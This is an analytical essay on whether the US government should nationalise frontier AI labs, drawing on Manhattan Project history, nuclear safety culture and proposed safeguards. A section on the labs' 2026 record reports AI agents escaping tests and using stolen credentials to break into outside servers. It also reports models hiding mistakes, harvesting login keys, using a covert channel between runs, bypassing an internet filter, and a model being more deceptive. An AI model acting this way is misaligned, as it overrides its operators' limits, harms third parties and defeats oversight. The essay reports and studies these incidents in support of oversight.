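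In a survey published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than three quarters of the American AI professionals who responded felt positive or neutral about working with the Defense Department. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers for a study published in 2021. A majority strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and covered projects, which people can usually decline. Neither covered whether respondents would stay if the government owned their employer.

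Past changes of control are better evidence because people actually had to decide whether to stay. J. Daniel Kim, an economist who studied American technology startups with census records, found that 33 percent of employees whose company had been bought left the buyer within a year, compared with 12 percent of similar people the buyer had hired normally. The share leaving after a government takeover could be lower, since many people who join a startup dislike large companies of any kind, or higher, since the buyers in Kim's data could offer shares and did not require a security clearance.

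When OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Altman was back within five days. The employees had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company's survival. If the government took over a single lab and removed a popular leader, the staff might well threaten to leave together.

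Government technologists have also quit over a change of management. In February 2025, 21 people resigned from the former U.S. Digital Service, which Trump had turned into the Department of Government Efficiency. They were about a third of the staff left from the old service, according to the Associated Press. They had already accepted government pay, and they left because they objected to the new purpose. The Power Jets engineers similarly resigned when they could no longer build their own engines.

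### Federal talent schemes

The government has tried several ways to borrow technical talent without taking over a company. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. More than eighty years after the dispute at Los Alamos, some senior people in AI were evidently willing to serve in uniform. But the unit is poor evidence of how most researchers would react to full-time orders. Its members volunteered for only a few weeks of service a year and could keep their private jobs, and most researchers are not executives who sell to the military.

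The U.S. Tech Force, announced in December 2025, aimed to hire about 1,000 mostly early-career technologists for up to two years, at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. That is good pay for a young software engineer in government, but far below what the leading labs pay experienced researchers. The program can bring in people to install and run AI systems, but it was not designed to recruit the few who know how to train a frontier model.

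Trump also has an AI talent reserve. In *China's Sputnik moment*, Siskind (2026) asks whether it will succeed where an earlier one stalled. Even if it does, a reserve can call only on people who have agreed to help. It would be useful in an emergency lasting a few weeks, but training a new model takes much longer.

### When AI does part of the work

In the 1940s, only another person could replace a physicist who left. A government that took over an AI lab today would also get models that do some of the lab's research. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes the figure in its title from a company securities filing. In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, although the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26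 percent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

Google DeepMind was more cautious. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab found no significant speed-up in its overall progress. But in November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

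These figures help the case for a takeover in one way. A copy of the model can keep working after its makers resign, and it doesn't need a salary or a security clearance. If Claude's share of the research kept rising as fast as it did between February and August, a state lab might need only a small team to direct it. The government could then concentrate on keeping a few hundred people and pay them extremely well. Employees would have less power to stop a takeover by leaving, especially if the lab had documented its methods well enough for newcomers and AI agents to follow.

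The same trend could make losing any of the remaining researchers more damaging. If one researcher directs hundreds of AI agents, his resignation disrupts their work as well as his own. Somebody still has to choose which experiments get scarce compute, notice when a model's results are misleading and decide whether a new model is safe enough to use. The people who do this best probably also have the most money and the most job offers. A walkout by fifty people might then do as much damage as one by several hundred would have done a few years earlier.

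For now the second argument seems stronger. At both labs, people still supervise most of the important work, and a model that loses its developers soon falls behind newer ones. A state lab that wanted to remove the limits Anthropic trains into Claude would also need people who know how to retrain it, and some of them might have resigned over that request. But Claude's share of Anthropic's research went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so the first argument could become the stronger one before a government finished taking over a lab.

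## What would happen to safety culture

A government takeover would not reliably make an AI lab safer. The US government has run some of the world's safest nuclear reactors on Navy ships, but it has also let radioactive waste leak from tanks at Hanford. The sixth premise requires that safety hold or improve, and that seems to depend less on who owns a lab than on how the owner runs it.

Safety culture means an organization's habits and rules for dealing with danger. The term became common after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. Counting accidents is a poor way to judge safety culture when disasters are rare, because a careless organization can be lucky for years. Outsiders can learn more by checking whether people report dangers, both to someone who can act and to anyone at risk. They can also check whether objections reach decision-makers, what happens to those who object, and whether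 anyone has the power to stop the work and uses it when stopping is expensive.

### Reporting and stopping in the bomb project

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting of theorists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air, which might set the atmosphere on fire. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton later recalled thinking that if the risk was real, "these bombs must never be made", a remark quoted in Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*. Hans Bethe soon worked out that the air would lose heat too fast for the reaction to spread. Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded. They found a comfortable margin of safety but still thought further work desirable.

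The physicists handled this danger fairly well. They reported it at once to a superior who was apparently prepared to stop. But a small group checked its own calculation in secret, and the rest of the world had no say in a risk it shared. The physicists could also settle the question with equations, while AI researchers have no comparable way to work out whether a new model will escape their control.

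The physicists designed Hanford's reactor with 1,500 fuel tubes, but engineers at DuPont, the contractor, insisted on adding 504 more in case it fell short. The first full-size reactor started up in September 1944, lost power within hours and shut down. The physicists traced the problem to xenon-135, a gas that forms during fission and absorbs the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Putting uranium in the spare tubes gave the reactor enough extra power to overcome it. The spare tubes rescued the production schedule and did not prevent an accident, but they show the value of letting experienced engineers overrule people in a hurry.

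Los Alamos was slower to learn. On August 21, 1945, after Japan had agreed to surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core, with no other scientist in the room, to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick, the core briefly went critical, and he died 25 days later. The laboratory then required at least two people and audible radiation alarms for such experiments. The following May, Louis Slotin demonstrated a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver instead of the usual spacers to hold two halves of a metal shell apart. The screwdriver slipped, the core went critical again, and he died nine days later.

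Seven other people were in the room with Slotin, which satisfied the new rule on how many had to be present but didn't prevent the accident. Colleagues, reportedly including Enrico Fermi, had warned him, but nobody made him stop. The laboratory switched to remote control for this work only after his death. Both accidents happened after the war was over, so wartime urgency can't fully explain them.

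The project treated some outsiders much worse than its own staff. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it and set safe limits for workers. A presidential advisory committee concluded in 1995 that, with one possible exception, the patients had not given informed consent. In April 1947 a commission official told staff to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The public did not learn most of the patients' names until 1993, when the newspaper reporter Eileen Welsome revealed them.

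Hanford's neighbors also waited decades for the facts. Wartime builders installed the first underground waste tanks as a temporary measure. The site eventually had 177 tanks holding about 56 million gallons of waste, and the Energy Department suspects that more than 60 have leaked. In December 1949 the operators deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine in an experiment on detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People downwind learned of it in 1986. Reporting worked better within the site. Hanford's health staff measured iodine on nearby vegetation early on and persuaded managers to let the fuel cool for longer, which reduced the releases.

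Managers had good reason to hear about anything that might stop the plant from working or injure its staff, but no such reason to tell the neighbors, and they could use secrecy rules as an excuse not to. An AI lab's most serious risks also fall mainly on people outside it.

### What happened to objectors

In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack would set off an arms race. It reached the War Department with a note from Compton about what he thought it had left out. Four physicists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, then advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The four also had limited influence. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that they were not full members of the committee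 advising the president, and that officials had set up their panel partly to appease worried scientists.

Leo Szilard tried to reach the president directly. In July he and 69 others at Chicago signed a petition that asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published surrender terms. It warned of "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Szilard sent it through official channels, as the rules required. General Groves held it until August 1, while Truman was in Germany, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

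Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos once he knew that Germany was not close to a bomb, persuaded even fewer people. By his later account, security officers accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that their evidence was wrong, but had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

These men objected mainly to how the government might use the bomb, not to careless work. Elected leaders are arguably the right people to decide that, but they can't weigh objections that never reach them. The technical warnings about the atmosphere and the reactor got through because the people in charge needed the answers.

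Dissenting through formal channels was safer only up to a point. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them three months later, as he was entitled to. But in 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, and the charges against him included his opposition to the bomb. (The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022.) An employee who loses a clearance in a classified field can no longer work anywhere in that field, so the power to revoke clearances would give a state AI lab a very strong way to discourage dissent, even if the lab never used it.

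### The commission that regulated itself

The Atomic Energy Commission had to develop nuclear technology and keep it safe. It made the country's weapons, and the 1954 law that opened reactors to private owners required it to both encourage nuclear power and license the plants.

The two duties conflicted when a power company planned to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. In June 1956 the commission's safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe. The commission kept the report from the public and issued a construction permit in August. Congress heard about the advice because one commissioner, Thomas Murray, disagreed with his colleagues and mentioned it. In October 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and little radiation escaped.

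Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote the industry. The weapons plants went to a different agency and soon afterward to the Energy Department, which continued to supervise its own safety. Congress did not create an outside safety board for the plants until 1988. The next year, FBI agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Neither government ownership nor the use of a contractor had protected the plant's neighbors.

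If the Energy Department ran a national AI lab and answered to the president for the lab's speed, it would be in the same position as the old commission.

### The Navy's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover's program to power ships with nuclear reactors is the best evidence that a state can run dangerous technology well. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The Navy reports no reactor accident since then, in more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). It has lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, with 228 people on board. Investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss, although *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down and left the crew without the power to surface.

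The Army ran reactors too, in the same years and under the same Atomic Energy Commission. At one of them, SL-1 in Idaho, the control rods that held back the chain reaction kept sticking. Crews reported this in their logs, but nobody shut the reactor down permanently. On January 3, 1961, an operator lifted the central rod too far by hand, causing an explosion that killed all three men there.

Independent regulation does not explain the difference. Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the commission, so his office designed the reactors, bought them and supervised their safety. Formally, he had the same conflict of interest that served the public badly at Fermi 1.

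His long tenure probably mattered more. He ran the program from 1949 until 1982, so he could not leave a bad design for a successor to fix. He interviewed the officers who would operate the reactors and rejected many of them. His representatives at shipyards and contractors wrote to him directly, so managers could not easily hide problems. He also kept mostly to one type of reactor and changed it slowly. The crews lived close to the reactors, and one serious accident could have closed foreign ports to the whole nuclear fleet.

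Rickover was unusual and often tyrannical, and a program that needed another leader like him would be fragile. But the program's safety record has stayed good under his successors, who serve eight-year terms under a 1982 executive order, so its rules and habits evidently help.

A state AI lab could copy the long term of office, direct reporting and strict selection of operators in Rickover's program, but it would fall behind the frontier if it also copied the program's slow pace of change. Rickover's engineers also understood their reactors much better than anyone understands a frontier model.

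### The labs' record in 2026

The private labs have had serious failures of their own. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

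OpenAI then reviewed its older incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that models had hidden mistakes, searched public code for login keys, and used an internal software store as a message board between training runs that were supposed to be separate. The oldest case dated from the previous October, about eleven months before the public heard of it. Under a new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident, but OpenAI still decides which cases count. It promises to publish clear cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, with no fixed limit for complicated ones. Employees who argue for disclosing an incident and are overruled can take the case to senior leaders.

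Anthropic also reviewed more than 141,000 past cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three escapes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Misconfigured test networks had let Claude models reach real computers on the internet. Two affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused nonessential training.

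Telling victims within weeks or months is a great improvement on Hanford, though outsiders know only about the incidents the labs found and chose to publish.

OpenAI also paused some frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's own explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that the company's coming Astra model might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety policy.

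On September 20 an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it off the live internet, and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company ended that run. After admitting that its safety argument assumed the agent could not get online, it halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

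OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people gave it.

These decisions set OpenAI back, but only to a limited extent. ChatGPT kept running during the September pause, and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A longer halt would be harder for a company to undertake alone. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had talked to staff earlier in September about a voluntary pause with rival labs, but agreement looked difficult. OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had closed its $200-a-month plan to new customers, so a skeptic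 could suspect that caution was not its only reason to slow down.

An early version of Anthropic's safety policy implied that the company would pause development if it could not show that a model was safe. By 2025, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the policy let the company lower its own requirements if a less careful rival was overtaking it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that this would do little good while competitors carried on. Critics took this as proof that the company had put commercial competition ahead of its principles, and a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety in November cited the decision when it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but its promise was still least reliable in the situation it was written for.

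The evidence on dissent is the most disputed. In October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a breach of trust. It said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three dispute this account. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that how the company had talked about the dismissals was making colleagues afraid to disagree.

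OpenAI has not said exactly what the three disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. If Korbak is right, the company punished someone for cooperating with investigators it had invited. Either way, the three could publish their letter and talk to reporters. In a classified project, doing so could be a crime if the details were secret.

A private lab's managers therefore have much the same double role as the old Atomic Energy Commission. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The labs also have some outside supervision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents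 to the state and protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

### What state control would change

A state owner could remove the pressure that Anthropic cited when it weakened its pledge. With all frontier work in one project, the government could set a single threshold for stopping. The project would have to justify its budget to Congress, which can demand documents and question officials under oath. An inspector general, the internal watchdog that most large agencies have, would have a legal right to the project's records. Voters have no say over who runs OpenAI, but they can remove a president.

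Some of these gains don't require a takeover. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that in June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for common rules on accountability and for stronger public bodies to test models before release. A company has its own reasons to want rules that also bind its rivals, but common rules are meant to bind every company.

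State control would also bring military deadlines, which can create as much pressure as commercial ones. Truman's advisers wanted the Trinity test done before he met Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945. A thunderstorm on the night of the test could have brought radioactive debris down on nearby towns. Groves and Oppenheimer waited 90 minutes and went ahead when the weather cleared. The Army had trucks ready but evacuated nobody, although some ranches got heavy fallout, and it told the public that an ammunition dump had exploded. An AI project that the government justified as a race with China would probably have similar deadlines.

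Classification would leave fewer people able to notice mistakes. Inspectors with clearances would still have access, but METR might not, and most academics and journalists would not. Researchers could not discuss their work with friends at other labs. The defense officials who would be among the project's main users have also objected, in their dispute with Anthropic, to a developer's limits on its own model.

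Judging by the historical evidence, a hurried, secret project under a single department would probably be less safe than the labs are now. A project run more like Rickover's might be safer. But people who want a Manhattan Project for AI usually want speed, and Rickover's program is an odd model for that.

### Safeguards for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven groups of safeguards for a government AI project. Most draw on precedents, but some of these support the proposals much more strongly than others.

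| Proposal | Closest precedent | What experience shows |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency warnings go straight to the president and the project's overseers | CRITIC, an intelligence alert system set up in 1959 | It cut delivery to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year |
| A panel outside the objector's chain of command settles technical disagreements | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's three-person panels | Agencies use such channels, but fear of retaliation deters staff, and their legal protection is untested |
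| Any technical employee can halt a training run | The cord on Toyota's assembly lines, and stop-work rules in construction | It works for short stops over visible faults |
| A board of experts can forbid a training run or an internal use | The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | That board can inspect and advise, but the Energy Department may reject its advice |
| A special inspector general audits the safety work | Watchdogs for Afghan reconstruction and the 2008 bank rescue | They examined public programs and spending, not AI |
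| The project must prove that each stage is safe | Reactor licensing | It works for designs that engineers understand |
| A separate team develops ways to check an AI treaty | A joint US-Soviet experiment in 1988 on measuring nuclear tests | Rivals can cooperate on this, but checking computation is a different problem |
| The board limits how far AI may speed up the research | None | Untested |

The plan also includes an office to track foreign progress and prepare for crises. This office is separate from the people building the AI, which is sensible because builders who want more money have a reason to exaggerate foreign progress.

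The halt procedure is worked out in the most detail. An employee who saw something alarming would tell a designated person, who would stop the run. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Keeping the run stopped for more than an hour or so would require a written justification, and then approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Because a brief stop is easy but a long one is harder, the procedure limits the damage a saboteur or a nervous employee could do. When a Toyota worker pulls the cord, though, the factory loses some minutes and everyone can go and look at the fault, whereas somebody who halted a training run on thousands of chips might have only a suspicion to show for it.

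The board would need a supermajority to let a model pass each of the plan's checkpoints, such as the start of training or the first use inside the project. At each one, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Reactor designers can do this because they can estimate how often a core will melt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects fewer than one large accident of that kind in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can calculate such a figure for an advanced AI model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and says they are harder for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project that obeyed these rules would probably have to pause.

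A binding board is therefore the most important proposal and one of the least tested. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can bind companies, but it licenses plants that other people build, and no president has relied on one of them to win a war or a race. Finding members would also be difficult, since the project might already employ most of the people who understand its models. Even a board created by Congress might not stay independent. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Hanson said he received no reason.

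### Power in one place

The safeguards deal mostly with accidents and loss of control. Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves out the danger of concentrated power, though the plan includes an internal coup among the crises to prepare for. For Davidson and Hadshar, that danger was the main reason to prefer several projects to one.

Gibbons compares the heads of AI labs with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. In both cases, one person makes decisions that could harm millions, although the harm from a model comes later and through other people's misuse. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some members of Congress have tried to limit it. A takeover would leave fewer people with such power because the president would control both nuclear weapons and AI.

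An elected president is more accountable than a chief executive in most respects. But Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei compete with each other, need customers and have to obey the government. A president in charge of the only frontier lab would have no comparable rival at home, and secrecy would keep voters from learning much about the lab's work. Advanced AI also weakens an old protection. Leaders who wanted to spy on their opponents or rig an election have always needed the help of many people, some of whom might refuse or talk. Capable AI agents could do much of that work instead.

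Under the proposed rules, the president could order an immediate halt to training, and the board could block a model that was technically unsafe. Neither power would help if the president ordered the project to use a reliable model against political opponents. Congress would have to forbid such uses in advance and give someone outside the executive branch the access needed to detect them.

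## Where the comparison with the 1940s breaks down

Most conditions that helped the Manhattan Project succeed are missing from frontier AI in late 2026. The wartime government was the only customer for an atomic bomb, could tell when it had one, and led a country that accepted rationing and the draft. AI labs sell to almost anyone, have no agreed goal, and work in peacetime. The seventh premise, that the conditions of the 1940s hold today, is therefore mostly false, although a war or a sudden breakthrough could change that.

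### What a sound comparison needs

A historical comparison supports a prediction only if whatever produced the old result is also present in the new case. Other similarities don't help. Many AI researchers are young and brilliant, as the Los Alamos physicists were, but so were plenty of people on projects that failed. Some differences don't matter either. People at Los Alamos calculated with mechanical machines, which has no bearing on whether a government can run an AI lab.

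The Manhattan Project happened only once, so it is hard to tell which conditions mattered. For example, we cannot test whether the bomb would have come later without the war. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and at least two of them raise this problem.

Other large state projects offer limited evidence on whether this kind of mobilization requires total war. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952 and the United States landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, when neither was fighting a world war, so total war was apparently not essential. It was also not sufficient, since Germany was at war and had a head start in fission but did not build a bomb.

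### Private money and private customers

The government started the bomb program, paid for it and was the only possible buyer, whereas AI companies built their models mostly with private money and sell them to the public. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), an Arabic translation of his Financial Times column, the historian Adam Tooze considers this the main difference. He traces AI to the commercial logic of search engines and advertising, at a time when companies had taken over much research spending from the state. Technology companies first paid for AI with their own cash and later raised money on Wall Street.

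An official who wants to slow or redirect the work therefore has to worry about investors, which General Groves never had to do. In a newsletter post about the column, *Against historic normalization* (2026), Tooze repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. He also points out that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of catastrophe, people suspect them of wanting rules that protect their companies. Oppenheimer had no comparable financial interest in the bomb.

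However, the wartime government also redirected whole industries that had private origins. American carmakers had millions of customers until February 1942, when the government halted civilian production, and they spent the rest of the war making tanks, aircraft and engines. Iskander Rehman, a defense analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, adds that President Lincoln took over the telegraph network during the Civil War and that a wartime agency took control of merchant ships in the 1940s.

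These precedents show that a government can push private customers aside for a few years. But the Army could tell a carmaker fairly precisely what kind of tank it wanted, and Americans who wanted a new car couldn't buy one elsewhere. An AI lab's customers could switch to a competitor, if necessary a Chinese one.

### The missing finish line

The Trinity test showed that the bomb worked, but AI has no comparable test because people disagree about what artificial general intelligence (AGI) is and whether it would arrive all at once. When OpenAI and Microsoft revised their partnership in October 2025, they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

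Judging a rival's progress would be even harder than it was in the 1940s. Rehman describes how American and British weather planes caught radioactive dust from the first Soviet test on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe the Soviet Union had a bomb until they saw more evidence. Rehman doubts that either the United States or China would have good enough intelligence to tell when the other had built a superintelligence, and thinks even its builders might take time to recognize it.

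*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that nuclear weapons and AI models differ in what makes them valuable. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, so having one matters more than how advanced it is. A model's usefulness, however, depends on how good it is, and an old one has little value. The article allows that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting advantage, but calls this idea ambiguous and unproven.

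A government takeover of AI labs would be harder to manage because the project would have no defined endpoint. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, could judge a proposal by whether it would produce a bomb sooner. The head of a national AI project could always argue for one more training run, and Congress would not know when to return the labs to their owners.

Radar is the best example of a wartime project that succeeded without a fixed endpoint. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT kept improving its sets because the enemy kept adapting, but the Navy could still check whether a new set found more submarines than the old one. Radar seems a better match for AI than the bomb does, since it had many uses and improved step by step. It also offers less support for a government takeover of AI labs, because the government obtained radar through contracts.

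### One weapon and a general tool

Before the war, uranium had few uses beyond coloring glass and pottery, so the Army could buy up the supply without ruining an industry. AI, by contrast, is already part of ordinary business. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power still provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, while most uses of AI are likely to be commercial or, within the military, for tasks like decision support rather than weapons.

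A government can't easily take only the dangerous part of a general model, because a model that is good at repairing software is also good at finding ways to break into it. Gibbons quotes two specialists who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful model that users can improve. A lab can also sell the same model on the same terms to a hospital and a thief without knowing that one of them is a criminal.

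Rehman cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has found that general technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to use them often mattered more than where they were invented. If AI follows that pattern, a state lab that kept its best models secret would give up much of the national advantage it was supposed to secure.

When Congress put all nuclear technology under a state monopoly in 1946, no company was selling nuclear power, so consumers lost nothing. A similar monopoly on AI now would take away products that hundreds of millions of people use every week. This difference weakens a possible defense of the comparison, which is that nuclear technology also looked general at first and Congress later loosened its control, so it could likewise take over all of AI and return the harmless parts later.

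The first atomic bombs were also less powerful than people tend to remember. Tooze points out that they could destroy a city but not a civilization, and that humanity as a whole was endangered only with the arrival of the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. People who compare AI with the Manhattan Project because both could end the world are partly thinking of that later weapon.

### War, fear and consent

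The war gave the Manhattan Project a deadline. The Diff's *Longreads open thread* discusses an engineering history by Brian Potter, who attributes the project's early pace to the race with Germany. Later, officials wanted the bomb for the war against Japan, and they did not want to have to explain spending an unprecedented amount on a weapon that played no part in the war.

The war also made people much more willing to obey. Congress approved huge sums though only a few members knew what they were for, and workers moved to towns that were not on any map. The Trump administration has invoked the Manhattan Project without getting that kind of consent, and the comparisons gave officials no wartime powers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and the White House later compared its Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in scientific research,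 to the original.

Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, argues that some of the most important forces are nevertheless the same. He searches Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons scientists built something they knew to be terrible, and finds several that AI developers also give. One is that the enemy will build it anyway. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, warned the British government that an atomic bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. But they recommended building one, because Germany might be doing so and only the threat of a similar weapon could counter it. By the spring of 1941 James Chadwick, who later led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, thought the bomb was inevitable, and he started taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking 28 years later.

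Tallarita is right about this, and the history supports him. By 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, so for most of the Manhattan Project its leaders only imagined they were in a race. American officials could come to fear a Chinese AI program in the same way, whether or not China was close to superintelligence.

Only a few hundred scientists and officials had to be convinced that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Everyone else went along because the country was at war. A president who took over the AI labs in peacetime would have to persuade Congress, the courts, investors and the labs' own employees, many of whom don't believe that superintelligence is coming. According to several works in Hatz's review, the world has no shared view of AI's dangers comparable to the one about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima.

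### What secrecy achieved in the 1940s

The Manhattan Project had about 130,000 workers at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. The secrecy seems to have worked well against Germany and Japan, but it failed against the Soviet Union, which was an ally at the time.

Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the physics of the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, met a courier for Soviet intelligence in Santa Fe on June 2, 1945, six weeks before the Trinity test, and gave him a detailed description of the design. Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, was 19 when he started passing on what he knew. David Greenglass, an Army machinist there, made rough sketches of parts, and George Koval reported from Oak Ridge. The Army caught none of the four during the war. Investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, with the help of decoded Soviet telegrams, and the public did not learn about Koval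 until after his death in 2006.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet program, estimates that without spies it could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, so espionage probably saved two or three years. The American monopoly still lasted four years, mainly because the Soviet Union had to build its own plutonium plants, like those at Hanford, even though spies had supplied the bomb's design.

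Stolen model weights give a thief much more than a stolen design would, because they are the finished product. The thief needs chips to run the model but does not have to repeat the training. Harris and Harris warn that if a rival steals a new model's weights, the developer's lead in basic training immediately falls to zero. The rival may even pull ahead, since it still has its own discoveries and the money it would have spent on training. A country with more chips could keep some advantage by running more copies of the model or letting it work longer on each problem. Harris and Harris also say that an expert could explain some of the labs' most valuable methods in a ten-minute conversation, which is roughly the kind of leak the Manhattan Project failed to prevent.

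Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. One Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. Some of the works Hatz reviews propose controlling chips much as governments control nuclear material. They also concede that chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a trained model's weights. AI Frontiers argues that chip controls mostly buy time, and cites reports of large-scale smuggling into China.

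### Whether only a state can protect model weights

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that companies could not protect their secrets from a determined foreign state without government help. This is probably the most common security argument for a national project, and Harris and Harris offer the most detailed evidence for it. Lab insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. At one lab, staff joked that they were "the leading Chinese AI lab" because so much of their work was leaking. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy out the company's most valuable weights. He said managers knew about the flaws and left them unfixed for months.

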